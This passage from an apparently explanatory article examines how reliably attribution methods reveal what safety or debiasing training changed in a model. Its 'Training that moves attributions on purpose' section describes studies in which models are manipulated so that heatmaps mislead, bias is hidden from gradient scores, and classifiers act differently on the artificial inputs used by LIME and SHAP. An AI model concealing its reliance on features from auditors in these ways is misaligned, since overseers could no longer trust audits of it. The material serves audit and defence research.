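The result still depends on the choice of harmless data. If the safety examples are about weapons and the harmless examples are about cooking, the two sets of models may treat violent words differently for reasons unrelated to refusal. Harmless data from the same subject area is a stricter control.

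*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recommends instead applying the same method to a network with random weights and comparing the results. This removed some false discoveries in the paper's tests on probing, which involves training a small classifier to read information from a network's internal activity. The paper also calls correcting such errors a low bar. The bar is even lower for an audit, because a random network lacks far more than the safety training.

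### Testing many tokens

An auditor who doesn't choose a word in advance might test every token in a long prompt. With 200 tokens and a threshold of 0.05, there will be about 10 false positives on average, even if safety training affected none of the tokens more than harmless training did. The auditor could easily invent an explanation for a few of them afterwards. Because the scores within a model are related, the false positives may also come in clusters, so one audit might produce none and the next 40.

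The simplest correction divides the threshold by the number of tests. For 200 tokens that gives 0.00025, which would require 3,999 control models. It is more practical to take the largest change among the 200 tokens in each model and rank the real model's largest change among those of the controls. Nineteen controls are again enough to reach 0.05, and this threshold now limits the chance of any false positive in the whole prompt. The auditor first has to divide each token's changes by their spread across all 20 models to put the tokens on a common scale. Otherwise a token with erratic scores, such as the first one, could supply the largest change in almost every model and hide a smaller but real change in "kill".

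A word found in such a search needs confirming on new training runs. Testing the same models on new prompts isn't enough, because a chance effect of the random seed can change the word's attribution in those prompts too.

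## Models that behave alike but have different attributions, and the reverse

Control models help an auditor rule out chance, but they don't help if the attribution method can't detect the change. Suppose a refusal score depends on two features, each equal to 1 if a certain word is in the prompt and 0 otherwise. The base model computes $x_1 + x_2$ and the aligned model computes $2x_1x_2$. Both models output 2 when the prompt contains both words and 0 when it contains neither. For a prompt with both words, Integrated Gradients with a baseline of (0, 0) gives each word an attribution of 1 in both models, so Δφ is zero for both words. The offset is also unchanged. Yet deleting one of the words lowers the base model's output by 1 and the aligned model's by 2, because the aligned model's output is above 0 only when both words are present.

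Occlusion performs that deletion, so it gives each word a Δφ of +1. But it misses other changes. Suppose neither word affected the base model's output, but after training either one alone is enough to change it, as in the last row below. Deleting one word then makes no difference, because the other is still there. Occlusion therefore scores both words zero before and after training, while Integrated Gradients gives each a Δφ of +½.

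| Function | Neither word | One word | Both words | Integrated Gradients | Occlusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ + x₂ | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 and 1 | 1 and 1 |
| 2x₁x₂ | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 and 1 | 2 and 2 |
| x₁ + x₂ − x₁x₂ | 0 | 1 | 1 | ½ and ½ | 0 and 0 |

Shapley values match Integrated Gradients in all three rows. The methods disagree because each compresses the model's behaviour differently. Twenty words can be present or absent in over a million combinations, but an attribution summarises them in only twenty scores. Occlusion only removes single words from the full prompt, while the other two methods average over stages between the baseline and the full prompt. When features don't interact, all three methods give the same scores.

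Features in real models interact. Sarpong and Commey cite a study by Krishna and colleagues that compared six attribution methods on four tasks. The median rank correlation between two methods' explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

The disagreement can be useful to an auditor. In the second row, the occlusion scores add up to 4 although the output rose by only 2, which shows that the words work together. In the third row, they add up to 0 although the output rose by 1, which shows that either word alone is enough to produce the rise. Reporting Δφ for both methods is therefore safer than reporting it for one, but with three words, both methods can still miss a change in how the model reacts to any one of them alone.

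### A theorem about what scores can reveal

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved a general result of this kind. They asked what a feature's score tells a user about how the output responds when that feature changes a little and the others stay fixed. The user has two candidate answers, for example that the output rises with the feature or that it falls, and must choose between them from the scores alone. The theorem has three conditions:

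- The method is complete and linear. "Linear" here means that if the model is a sum of separate functions, one per feature, each feature's score depends only on its own function. Integrated Gradients and SHAP meet both requirements.
- The baseline lies outside the range of small changes that the user is asking about. If there are many baselines, some of them must.
- The class of possible models is rich enough to include either behaviour near the input, joined to straight lines further away. Neural networks of reasonable size qualify.

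Call the user's chance of being right when the first answer is true the specificity, and the chance when the second is true the sensitivity, each taken for the least favourable model. Then

$$\text{specificity} + \text{sensitivity} \le 1$$

Tossing a coin gives ½ + ½ = 1, so no rule that uses only the scores can guarantee anything better than guessing.

An example with a single feature, whose value is 1 and baseline is 0, shows why. Suppose model A computes $x$, while model B computes $3x$ up to $x = 0.5$ and $2 - x$ beyond that. Both models output 0 at the baseline and 1 at the input, so any complete method must give the feature a score of 1 in both. But raising the feature slightly above 1 raises A's output and lowers B's.

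The full proof generalises this example:

1. Choose a behaviour near the input, such as "rising".
2. Continue the function with a straight line outside that neighbourhood, leaving the slope of the line open.
3. By completeness, the score equals the output at the input minus the output at the baseline. The baseline lies on the line, so adjusting the slope can produce any score at all.
4. Do the same for the other behaviour and pick a slope that gives the same score. A rule that uses only the scores must treat the two models alike, so its chance of being right about one is its chance of being wrong about the other.

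Occlusion isn't complete in general, but it gives the same scores as the complete methods for models built this way, so it fails on them too.

The theorem limits what a user can infer from attribution methods that are complete and linear, such as Integrated Gradients and SHAP. Two papers from 2026 misdescribe it. Sarpong and Commey present it as a proof that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements, and *The Attribution Impossibility* presents it as a proof that no method can be both complete and linear.

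### What this means for a difference in scores

If A is the base model and B the aligned model, training has reversed the response to small changes in the feature, but the auditor finds that Δφ is zero and that the offset and the output on the prompt are unchanged.

The opposite error is just as easy to construct. If we leave model A unchanged near the input but lower its output at the baseline from 0 to −2, the feature's score rises from 1 to 3, so Δφ is +2 even though nothing has changed near the input. In this case the auditor can see a warning sign in the offset, which falls by 2. Having both models' scores instead of only their difference doesn't help in general, because the construction can combine any score with any behaviour near the input for each model.

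However, the theorem concerns the worst case. An aligned model is not an arbitrary network, and the theorem doesn't establish how often ordinary training produces a pair like A and B. Bilodeau and colleagues first studied this question with a simple family of functions, $ax^n - x$, with $a$ drawn from a bell curve. Under mild conditions on the baseline, a complete and linear score differed in sign from the slope for 25% to 50% of the functions.

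They then trained ten networks on each of five tabular and three image datasets. They tested whether attributions could be used to predict if raising or lowering a feature would increase the output, and if the output was unusually sensitive to that feature. Integrated Gradients and SHAP did little better than guessing in almost every case. The gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME (a method that fits a simple weighted sum to the model's outputs on altered copies of the input) did much better on some tabular tasks, but no method beat guessing on images.

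These tests put the baseline methods at a disadvantage. They covered changes of up to 10% of a feature's range, while Integrated Gradients covers the whole distance from a baseline that may be far away. On images, each feature was a single pixel. But when an auditor wants to know how much "kill" adds compared with "stop", "stop" is the baseline, and occlusion measures that difference exactly.

The theorem also no longer applies under some extra assumptions. If the model is a weighted sum of its inputs, all these methods recover its behaviour. If the auditor cares only about extremely small changes, the gradient is reliable, but this is of little use for text because users replace whole words.

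A known limit on how fast the output can change makes direct testing reliable, though it doesn't do the same for complete and linear scores. Suppose the output can change no faster than the input, and the auditor wants to know whether a 5% change in one feature can move the output by 1%. Bilodeau and colleagues' formula implies that five randomly placed runs would detect such an effect 92% of the time. The number of runs needed grows steeply when features change together, and they put it at roughly 20,000 for ten features. For a single word, the auditor can often just try the plausible replacements.

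### Correlated features and retrained models

The theorem in *The Attribution Impossibility* is about rankings meant to hold for every model a training procedure might produce. In the theorem, a ranking is faithful to a model if it puts the feature with the higher score first, stable if it stays the same for all the models, and complete if it decides every pair of features. This completeness is unrelated to the completeness of Integrated Gradients.

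The theorem assumes that for any two features in a correlated group, some model scores the first higher and another scores the second higher. The paper calls this the Rashomon property. Under that assumption, no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete at once.

The paper's example is a credit model that uses income and the debt-to-income ratio. A complete ranking must put one first, say income. If the ranking is also stable, it puts income first for every model. But in some model the debt-to-income ratio scores higher, so the ranking is unfaithful to that model.

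The proof checker Lean has verified the argument, along with several hundred related results. This shows that the conclusion follows from the assumptions, but not that the assumptions fit a given model. One of the verified formulas, for an idealised form of gradient boosting, predicts that when two features have a correlation of 0.9, the model uses the favoured one 5.3 times as much as the other. In the paper's test with one-split trees, the ratio was 2.0. The main theorem doesn't depend on that formula, but it does depend on the Rashomon property.

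Good evidence supports the property in models trained from scratch. A survey in the same paper found unstable attributions in 68% of 77 public datasets. The paper also proves that the property must hold if the training procedure treats the correlated features symmetrically. Fine-tuning usually doesn't treat them symmetrically, because it starts from a base model that may already favour one of them. Repeated fine-tuning may therefore keep producing the same order, and the auditor has to measure whether it does.

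If the order does vary, an auditor could easily report that training moved a lender's model from income to the debt ratio when another seed would have moved it back. The paper's remedy, called DASH, is to train many models with different seeds, average the sizes of their SHAP scores and report a tie when the average doesn't separate two features. The number of models it needs is

$$M = 2.71\,\frac{\sigma^2}{\Delta^2}$$

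where $\Delta$ is the average gap between the two features' scores and $\sigma$ is the spread of that gap across models. If the spread is three times the gap, this gives 25 models.

Averaging signed Δφ would be better for an audit. But the average shows what a training procedure tends to do, while users receive one particular model, which may actually rely on the debt ratio.

### Training that moves attributions on purpose

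A model's gradients can change a lot while its outputs barely change. Suppose the base model computes $x$ and the aligned model computes $x + 0.01\sin(1000x)$. Their outputs never differ by more than 0.01, but their gradients can differ by as much as 10. Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zero changes by at most 0.01, because the oscillations in the gradient mostly cancel when integrated along the path.

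Heo, Joo and Moon (2019), in *Fooling Neural Network Interpretations via Adversarial Model Manipulation*, showed that developers can deliberately make a model's heatmaps misleading while keeping its accuracy, by fine-tuning three image classifiers. Some of the fine-tuned models highlighted the frame of the picture instead of the object. Others were meant to swap the heatmaps for an elephant and a fire engine in images that contained both.

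Reducing the scores of the most important pixels worked on at least 96% of images for Grad-CAM, by the researchers' own threshold. The swap worked about 95% of the time for LRP on one network and almost never on another. Accuracy fell by between 0.2 and 3.1 percentage points. Grad-CAM had passed Adebayo and colleagues' randomisation tests, so a method that passes them can still be manipulated in this way.

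Similar accuracy doesn't prove that a model still uses the same pixels, so Heo and colleagues checked one manipulated model by altering pixels in the order of importance given by each heatmap. Using the original heatmap's order damaged the original and manipulated models' predictions almost equally. Using the manipulated heatmap's order did less damage than a random order. The manipulation had apparently changed the heatmap but not the pixels the model relied on.

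Wang, Tuyls and colleagues did much the same for text in *Gradient-based Analysis of NLP Models is Manipulable* (2020). They combined BERT classifiers with a small second network that hardly affected the answers but had large gradients on chosen words. The combined model gave the same answer as the original on 99% of film-review sentences and 98% of sentence pairs in a test of logical inference. The table shows how often the first word of a film-review sentence had the highest score. For the last column, they also retrained the original classifier to have small gradients.

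| Method | Original | Combined | Combined, after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input (size only) | 8.3% | 99.5% | 99.7% |
| SmoothGrad | 7.9% | 98.3% | 98.9% |
| Integrated Gradients | 2.2% | 2.8% | 47.8% |

On the inference task, Integrated Gradients was less affected by the manipulation, reaching only 5.6% even after the retraining. These scores came from the gradient of the loss, which does not depend on any term shared by all the logits, so explaining a difference between two logits would not have prevented the manipulation.

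Wang and colleagues say Integrated Gradients is resilient because it gives the same scores for any two models whose outputs match on every input. But the plain gradient has that property too. A likelier reason, as in the sine example, is that a network that adds little to the output along the whole path can't add much to the sum of the scores. Individual scores can still change if the changes cancel out.

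They also used the technique to hide bias. They trained a classifier to tell surgeons from physicians by their biographies, using data chosen to make it rely on gender. With gradient × input, pronouns such as "he" and "her" scored 15% above the average word in the original model and 56% below it in the combined model. An auditor who subtracted one set of scores from the other would conclude that training had reduced the bias. With Integrated Gradients, the pronouns stayed well above average in the combined model.

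In *You Shouldn't Trust Me*, Dimanov, Bhatt and colleagues (2020) retrained small networks on four tabular datasets with a penalty on the model's gradient with respect to a sensitive feature such as gender, race or age. The feature fell in the rankings of all six attribution methods they tried, including Integrated Gradients, LIME and a form of SHAP. In a model predicting income, Integrated Gradients placed gender among the top five features for about 4,500 people before the retraining and about five afterwards. Several measures of unfairness changed inconsistently, rising in some models and falling in others.

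This is weaker evidence that the scores were wrong. The original and retrained models disagreed on 7 to 20% of cases, depending on the dataset and feature, and test accuracy fell by 2 to 6 points. Retraining may have removed some of the reliance on gender. Dimanov and colleagues argue that much of it remained, because the retrained models were more accurate than models given a constant value for the sensitive feature.

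Methods that alter the input and rerun the model can fail in a different way, because the model may treat altered inputs differently from real ones. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019) built classifiers that decided purely by race or gender on real records but followed a harmless rule on records that looked artificial. LIME and SHAP both rely on artificial records, so they mostly measured the harmless rule. The researchers reported that neither method flagged the sensitive feature as important for any test case in data on criminal defendants, communities and loan applicants. Researchers were still proposing defences in 2025, including *SHLIME*.

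This trick depends on the gap between real and artificial inputs, so replacing "kill" with "stop" gives a hidden rule less to detect.

### Hidden reliance and ordinary side effects

In all four studies, the researchers set out to make the scores misleading. Most developers don't intend this, but their training can still change gradients substantially, because the usual losses reward correct outputs without directly constraining gradients. These unintended changes may go in any direction and vary with the seed.

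Some training changes attributions by design, with no intent to deceive. *Discriminative Feature Attributions* (Bhalla, Srinivas and Lakkaraju, 2023) considers a classifier of cows and camels whose answer changes when a tester blanks out the sky, only because the blanked image looks strange. The paper's method retrains the model so that removing irrelevant regions has little effect on its output, while keeping its outputs on ordinary photographs close to the original's. The sky should then lose attribution even though the model's answers on real photographs have hardly changed. Attributions can also stay informative after a model is trained on them, as they did in some language models debiased this way.

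Control models can separate an ordinary side effect from an unusual change, but they can't reveal that a developer deliberately manipulated the attribution scores. If a developer has lowered the score of "kill", the real difference will probably exceed every control difference and produce a small p-value. The p-value would be correct, because the score did change for a reason other than chance, but it wouldn't show that the model relies on the word less.

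Looking for signs of tampering in the weights may not work either. When Heo and colleagues added random noise to the weights, the manipulated model lost accuracy at much the same rate as the original, and its misleading heatmaps largely survived. Wang and colleagues point out that further fine-tuning might remove a manipulation, but the auditor then couldn't tell which of the two had changed the scores. They recommend using several methods, as different as possible, because they didn't know whether one model could fool every method.

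An auditor can check more directly by changing the feature itself in realistic inputs. If the attribution score of "kill" has collapsed but replacing the word with "stop" still lowers the refusal score as much as before, the fall in attribution is misleading, whether or not anyone intended it. The training code is a better place to look for evidence of intent, because a penalty on attributions would appear in the loss.

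## Tests on image classifiers whose true difference is known

Researchers can test whether an attribution difference is correct by making a known change to a model and then computing the attribution scores. Image classifiers suit this well because it is easy to paste something into a photograph, link it to a label during training and record which pixels it covers.

Researchers usually train two models, one that must use a particular feature to do its task and one that gains no accuracy from using it. Training doesn't always produce the intended difference, so they then remove the feature from test images and measure each model's accuracy. If accuracy falls sharply for the first model but not for the second, the feature matters more to the first, and an attribution method should give the feature a higher score in that model.

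### Objects, scenes and dogs

Yang and Kim (2019), in *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, built a benchmark called BAM that resembles an audit because it scores the difference between two models. They cut objects such as dogs and backpacks out of photographs and pasted them at random positions into scenes such as bedrooms and cornfields. Ten kinds of object and ten kinds of scene gave 100 combinations, with 1,000 images of each. They fine-tuned two copies of a ResNet-50 classifier pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They trained one copy to identify the object and the other to identify the scene.

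| Test images | Object network | Scene network |
|---|---|---|
| Object in a scene | 91.1% | 94.0% |
| Scene only | 9.7% | 95.5% |
| Object on grey | 93.1% | 9.8% |

The object network's accuracy had to fall to 10%, the rate expected from guessing among ten classes, on scenes without objects, because those images contain nothing for it to classify. The design of the data is better evidence that this network uses the objects. Every object appears equally often in every scene, so the scene carries no information about the object, and the network could not have classified 91% of objects correctly without using them. The scene network was slightly more accurate on scenes without objects.

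To compare the two networks, Yang and Kim scaled each heatmap to run from 0 to 1, using only positive attributions, and averaged it over the object's pixels. They averaged again over correctly classified images to get a single number, $G$, for each network. The model contrast score is the difference:

$$\text{MCS} = G(f_1) - G(f_2)$$

Here the object matters more to $f_1$ than to the other network, so a good method should give a large positive score. Looking only at the scene network would be misleading, because a method that scored every pixel zero would seem to correctly ignore the objects.

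The model contrast score is close to an average Δφ over a region, but it differs in two ways. First, scaling each heatmap makes the score more like a comparison of shares than of raw attributions. Second, the two networks have no output in common. The object network's heatmap is for "dog" and the scene network's is for "bamboo forest", so the score mixes a difference between the models with a difference in the output being explained.

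TCAV had the highest score, with Grad-CAM just behind. TCAV scores concepts rather than pixels. It learns a direction in the network's internal activity from examples with and without a concept, here 100 images with dogs and 100 without, and measures how the output changes along that direction. The auditor therefore has to name the concept in advance.

A second experiment avoids the mismatch in outputs because all its networks classify scenes. Yang and Kim trained ten networks on images from ten scene classes. For the first network, every bamboo forest image had a dog in it. Each later network had dogs in every image of one more class, until all ten classes had them. A dog is therefore a strong clue to the scene for the first network and no clue for the last. The table gives accuracy on bamboo forests.

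| Scene classes with a dog | Dog present | Dog removed | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97% | 78% | 19 |
| 2 | 98% | 77% | 21 |
| 3 | 96% | 81% | 15 |
| 4 | 95% | 75% | 20 |
| 5 | 96% | 78% | 18 |
| 6 | 95% | 81% | 14 |
| 7 | 92% | 93% | −1 |
| 8 | 93% | 93% | 0 |
| 9 | 92% | 93% | −1 |
| 10 | 95% | 93% | 2 |

Removing the dog lowered accuracy by 14 to 21 points in the first six networks and by almost nothing in the last four. Yang and Kim describe the drop as generally shrinking as dogs become more common, but it looks more like a single step between two groups of networks. A method could therefore correlate well with these figures just by separating the two groups.

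Yang and Kim compared each network with the one trained on dogs everywhere. The scores from Grad-CAM and TCAV closely followed the fall in accuracy, while those from the other methods, including Integrated Gradients, changed much less. Guided backpropagation's scores barely changed, and the dog's outline stayed visible in its heatmaps for every network. This is consistent with the method's failure when researchers randomised a network's weights.

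The plain gradient also had a low contrast score, although it was among the best methods in the benchmark's tests on a single network. In one of those tests, Yang and Kim added a dog-like patch and adjusted it until the network's outputs hardly changed. With most methods, though not the gradient or Grad-CAM, over 80% of images still had much more attribution on the patch than on the pixels it covered. A method that rarely highlights irrelevant features in one model can therefore be poor at showing how two models differ.

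*Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (Zhou, Booth and colleagues, 2021) raises two objections to the benchmark. A network can recognise a scene without using the dog that always appears in it, so the dog may not deserve a high score. Accuracy can also fall on altered images just because they are unfamiliar. Six networks did lose accuracy, which largely answers the first objection for them but not the second, because none of them had been trained on bamboo forests without dogs.

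### Planted signals and clean models

The researchers in BAM knew where to look, but auditors often don't. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested how much that matters. They planted one of three signals in the training images of a single class: a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background. The tasks were estimating age from X-rays of hands, grading arthritis from X-rays of knees and identifying dog breeds.

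They checked whether each model relied on a signal by adding it to images that the model had assigned to classes not linked with that signal. If the model then assigned more than 85% of these images to the linked class, it counted as affected. A clean model had to stay below 10% for all three signals and every class.

They then used SSIM, a similarity score where 1 means identical, to compare the heatmaps with an ideal one that highlighted only the planted signal. The table covers images that contained the tag. The difference between the affected and clean models is the closest equivalent here to a model contrast score.

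| Task and method | Affected models | Clean models | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hands: gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | +0.09 |
| Hands: SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | +0.13 |
| Hands: Integrated Gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | +0.21 |
| Hands: guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | +0.20 |
| Dogs: gradient | 0.71 | 0.76 | −0.05 |
| Dogs: SmoothGrad | 0.76 | 0.73 | +0.03 |
| Dogs: Integrated Gradients | 0.79 | 0.77 | +0.02 |
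| Dogs: guided backpropagation | 0.88 | 0.81 | +0.07 |

An auditor who saw only an affected model's heatmaps would probably suspect the tag, and would be right. But the clean models' heatmaps also resembled the tag-only heatmap, although those models hardly used the tag. On dog photographs, the resemblance was nearly the same for affected and clean models, and with the gradient method it was slightly stronger for the clean ones. Guided backpropagation produced the closest match to the tag-only heatmap in affected models, but it also gave the strongest false impression that clean models relied on the tag.

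Background blur was harder to detect. Even on blurred images from affected models, the similarity to the ideal was only 0.13 to 0.21 for hands and 0.29 to 0.35 for dogs. Heatmaps that respond to edges may have done badly because a blur covers a wide area and removes detail. Another table in the appendix, with different labels, gives 0.49 to 0.92 for affected hand models with blur. If it measures the same thing, the size of this failure is uncertain.

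Adebayo and colleagues compared heatmaps from affected and clean models on images without the signal, to represent an auditor who doesn't know about it. If the heatmaps were very similar, the auditor would get no warning. On hand X-rays in the tag experiment, the similarity was 0.75 for guided backpropagation and 0.35 to 0.39 for the other methods. They concluded that none of the methods would reliably reveal the problem.

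That conclusion is well supported for guided backpropagation. For the other methods, 0.2 to 0.4 is weak similarity by the paper's own guide, so the heatmaps did differ. But the measures don't include a control difference, so they can't show whether the heatmaps differed more than those of two clean models with different seeds would.

People using the heatmaps did no better. Adebayo and colleagues asked 200 participants, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model before, to rate from 1 to 5 how strongly they would recommend a dog-breed classifier. Those who saw SmoothGrad heatmaps of an affected model gave it a median rating of 3, whether or not the researchers had warned them about possible planted signals. Only participants who had both the warning and TCAV results rejected the affected model, with a median rating of 2.

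### Information that people can't see

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, reached a more favourable result by replacing the human judge with a trained classifier. For each planted signal, they trained 100 affected and 100 clean models with different starting weights. They then trained the classifier on heatmaps from 70 models of each kind to identify which kind had produced each heatmap. The score is the classifier's accuracy on heatmaps from the remaining 60 models, where 50% is chance.

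The tests used two collections of simple computer-generated shapes. The results below are for Integrated Gradients. The "unrelated" columns cover images without the planted signal, from classes never linked with it.

| Planted signal | dSprites, all images | dSprites, unrelated | 3dshapes, all images | 3dshapes, unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square | 80% | 59% | 100% | 100% |
| Stripe | 83% | 69% | 99.6% | 99.7% |
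| Noise | 72% | 61% | 98.7% | 98.4% |

On 3dshapes, the classifier could almost always recognise an affected model even from an unrelated image, where people could see nothing obviously wrong in the heatmap. Similarity scores would have missed this. Cardozo and colleagues tried Adebayo and colleagues' comparison of affected and clean models on invented heatmaps, and it gave similarity scores of 0.991 for a perfect attribution method and 0.996 for pure noise.

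The two studies don't really contradict each other, because they asked different questions. Adebayo and colleagues asked whether heatmaps would alert someone who had never met the problem. Cardozo and colleagues measured whether heatmaps contain enough information for a program to detect the problem after training on 70 models with exactly that problem. They describe the signal as unknown, but it was unknown only in that nobody told the program where to look. An auditor with one base model and one aligned model has no such training set.

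Their design accounts for random variation, because the classifier has to find a difference that holds across many seeds. But it tests only whether the models differ, and a high score doesn't show that the heatmaps highlight the right pixels. On unrelated images, an ideal heatmap would highlight the shape for both kinds of model, so the classifier's near-perfect accuracy there suggests that it was using something else. The clean models had also trained on clean images, so the classifier may have detected exposure to the signal rather than reliance on it. Adding the signal to randomly chosen training images for the clean models would separate exposure from reliance.

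### How much attribution reaches the planted feature

Zhou and colleagues found a way to guarantee that a model uses a feature, without having to remove it afterwards. They randomly labelled photographs of two bird species, so that nothing in the original pictures could predict the labels. They then altered only the images with the positive label, for example by adding a watermark or blurring the edges. A network that predicts the labels accurately must be using the alteration. On their 200 test images, the chance of reaching 95% accuracy by luck is less than 1 in 10⁴³.

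Of 100 networks that they trained this way, 70 passed 95%. For these, they measured the share of attribution that fell in the region the alteration could affect:

$$\text{share} = \frac{\sum_{i \in R} |\phi_i|}{\sum_i |\phi_i|}$$

Here $R$ is the region, and the sum in the denominator covers the whole image. They expected a share close to 100%. SHAP came closest, averaging 69%, but the region covered 40% of the image on average, so an uninformative heatmap would have scored about 40%. Expecting 100% may also be too strict, because the formula sums absolute values, and tiny random scores on thousands of unused pixels can amount to a large share.

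A further test on the same networks, closer to an audit, followed the share as each network trained. As a network's accuracy rose, it must have been relying more on the alteration, so the share should have risen too. The share rose for SHAP with a watermark, but the trend was weak or noisy for the other methods and alterations. An auditor comparing early and later versions of one of these networks would usually have missed a change that took it from guessing to near-perfect accuracy.

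Zhou and colleagues also varied how often the new labels agreed with the original species, from half the time, as before, to always. They calculated that at 80% agreement, the altered region should still get at least 70% of the credit in a perfect classifier. With watermarks, the credit SHAP gave this region fell as expected when agreement rose, and so did the credit from the gradient on images that had the watermark. No method showed the expected decline consistently for the other alterations.

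Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) tested more methods on a smaller target in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*. They fine-tuned classifiers to give a wrong answer when an image contained a small patch, such as a smiley face or a clownfish. In a ResNet-50, the four patches worked on 92 to 98% of images. The researchers then measured how well 16 attribution methods highlighted the patch, and compared them with an edge detector, which doesn't use the network. Only occlusion consistently beat the edge detector.

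Casper and colleagues scored heatmaps from the fine-tuned classifiers alone, without subtracting the original network's. Subtraction would partly cancel edges that both networks respond to, so an attribution difference might have done better.

### Features missing from the test image

Even a good attribution method has trouble when the feature a model learned to rely on is missing from the image. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) describes a ResNet-18 fine-tuned to tell sheep from cows, using training images in which a red patch revealed the class. The network then often mistook sheep without the patch for cows. Grad-CAM could not show the cause on those images because they had no patch to highlight.

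A network can treat such an absence as evidence. In *What is Missing?*, Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues (2026) give the example of a classifier that may recognise an Irish setter partly because the picture lacks the snout of another breed. An ordinary heatmap for "Irish setter" can't highlight that snout, because it isn't in the picture. They instead explain the setter score on pictures of other breeds, where the snout should get a negative attribution. They also found that debiasing works better when it accounts for absences.

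An auditor would therefore compute Δφ for an answer on inputs that normally lead to a different answer. Suppose safety training made a chatbot refuse unless a prompt contains a reassuring word such as "software". On a refused prompt without that word, no token will show the change. The auditor would find it by computing Δφ for the refusal score on prompts that contain the word and that the model answers.

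### Recent comparisons before and after training

Sztukiewicz, Stępka and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the Relationship Between Debiasing and Artifact Removal using Saliency Maps*, compared the same network before and after debiasing. They fine-tuned a ResNet-50 to detect smiles on photographs chosen so that neckties correlated with smiling, then applied several debiasing methods. Most reduced the gap in error rates between people with and without neckties. The methods that changed the network's processing also tended to reduce attribution in the necktie area, under both LRP and Integrated Gradients.

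One debiasing method only moved the threshold for deciding that someone is smiling. This changed the decisions but left the heatmaps exactly as they were, as a uniform shift in a refusal score would. The other results are harder to judge. The gap in error rates shows that behaviour changed, but Sztukiewicz and colleagues did not remove the neckties to check how much each network still used them. Some of the largest reductions also came from methods designed to suppress the necktie concept inside the network.

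Subtracting attributions can also help with cues that people can't see. In *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations*, Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues (2025) studied networks that might be using a person's sex as a shortcut, for example to detect fluid around the lungs in chest X-rays. They compared the network under test with one trained for the same task on balanced data and another trained to predict sex. For each of the three, they ranked image regions by average attribution. They then measured whether the tested network's ranking still agreed with the sex predictor's after they removed what the balanced network's ranking could explain.

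When sex almost determined the label in the training data, this correlation was 0.91 for X-rays and 0.96 for a similar task on face photographs, both with a ResNet-50. As the researchers added counterexamples, the correlation fell towards zero for X-rays and became negative for faces, while accuracy for the worst-served group rose. By contrast, a simple classifier could predict sex about equally well from the internal activity of biased and balanced networks. The change in correlation is good evidence that attribution can track a graded change, but Achara and colleagues had to know which attribute to suspect, and nobody knows which regions of a chest X-ray an attribution for sex should highlight.

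Some explainers are trained to produce heatmaps, and an auditor who reuses one from the base model could also miss the change from fine-tuning altogether. *Learn to Rank* (2026) trained such an explainer on a vision transformer before fine-tuning tied a white circle to the label "sunglasses". The explainer at first highlighted ordinary features of the class when applied to the fine-tuned network. It came to highlight the circle only as it was adjusted to that network over up to five rounds.

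### What separated success from failure

The table sorts the clearest results by whether the attribution moved as the known change required.

| Outcome | Examples |
|---|---|
| Right direction | Grad-CAM and TCAV on dogs in scenes (Yang and Kim); SHAP on watermarks (Zhou and colleagues) |
| Right direction, too small | Integrated Gradients on dogs in scenes (Yang and Kim); Integrated Gradients on tagged dog photographs (Adebayo and colleagues) |
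| Absent | Guided backpropagation on dogs in scenes (Yang and Kim); Grad-CAM on sheep without the patch (*Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*) |
| Wrong direction | Gradient on tagged dog photographs (Adebayo and colleagues) |

These results depended at least as much on the feature as on the method. Guided backpropagation's attributions barely changed with the dog's role in BAM, yet the method separated affected from clean hand models about as well as Integrated Gradients did. Methods did best when the feature was compact, visible and present in the test image, and when the researchers knew which region or concept to measure. They did worst when the feature was diffuse or missing, or when it received attribution even in a model that didn't use it.

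A word such as "kill" meets most of the favourable conditions because it appears in the prompt and the auditor can name it. A change in how the model responds to a prompt's tone is more like the background blur. The size of the change is less encouraging, because many of these researchers trained their models until a planted signal decided nearly every answer, and safety training may alter a word's influence far less.

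Zhou and colleagues recommend a dry run, in which developers test an attribution method on a model that is certain to use a known feature. An auditor could adapt this by fine-tuning a copy of the base model to refuse a random subset of prompts, with a harmless marker word added only to that subset. If the copy learns to refuse prompts containing the marker but Δφ does not pick the marker out, the method is unlikely to find a subtler change in "kill". A more demanding dry run would weaken the link between the marker and refusal until the change in behaviour was about as large as the one under audit.

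## Comparisons of debiased and safety-trained language models

Planting a known change is harder in a chatbot than in an image classifier, so most comparisons of language models before and after training have nothing to check the attribution scores against. The most direct test uses hate-speech classifiers. In *Bridging Fairness and Explainability*, Wang, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025) measured how unfairly several versions of a classifier treated different social groups, then tested whether attribution scores ranked the versions in the same order.

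### Measuring unfairness directly

The classifiers label online comments as toxic or non-toxic. Wang and colleagues took comments that mention a race, gender or religion, left out those with slurs, and swapped the identity words, so that a comment about Muslims became one about Christians or Jews. The individual unfairness of a prediction is the amount by which the swap changes the model's confidence in its original label:

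$$\text{IU}(x) = \left|\, f_{\hat y}(x) - \frac{1}{|G|-1}\sum_{g' \neq g} f_{\hat y}\big(x^{(g')}\big) \right|$$

Here $f_{\hat y}(x)$ is the model's probability for the label it gave the original comment, $g$ is the group the comment mentions, $G$ is the set of groups, and $x^{(g')}$ is the comment rewritten to mention group $g'$. Suppose a model gives a comment about Muslims an 80% probability of being toxic, and the Christian and Jewish versions 70% and 60%. The two rewritten versions average 65%, so the unfairness is 15 percentage points.

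They trained seven versions of BERT for each type of bias, one with ordinary fine-tuning and six with debiasing methods. Three of these methods change the training data. Group balance and group-class balance even out how often groups and labels appear, and counterfactual augmentation adds copies of comments with the identity words swapped. The rest change the training process. The table gives the average unfairness, in percentage points, on test comments from the Civil Comments dataset.

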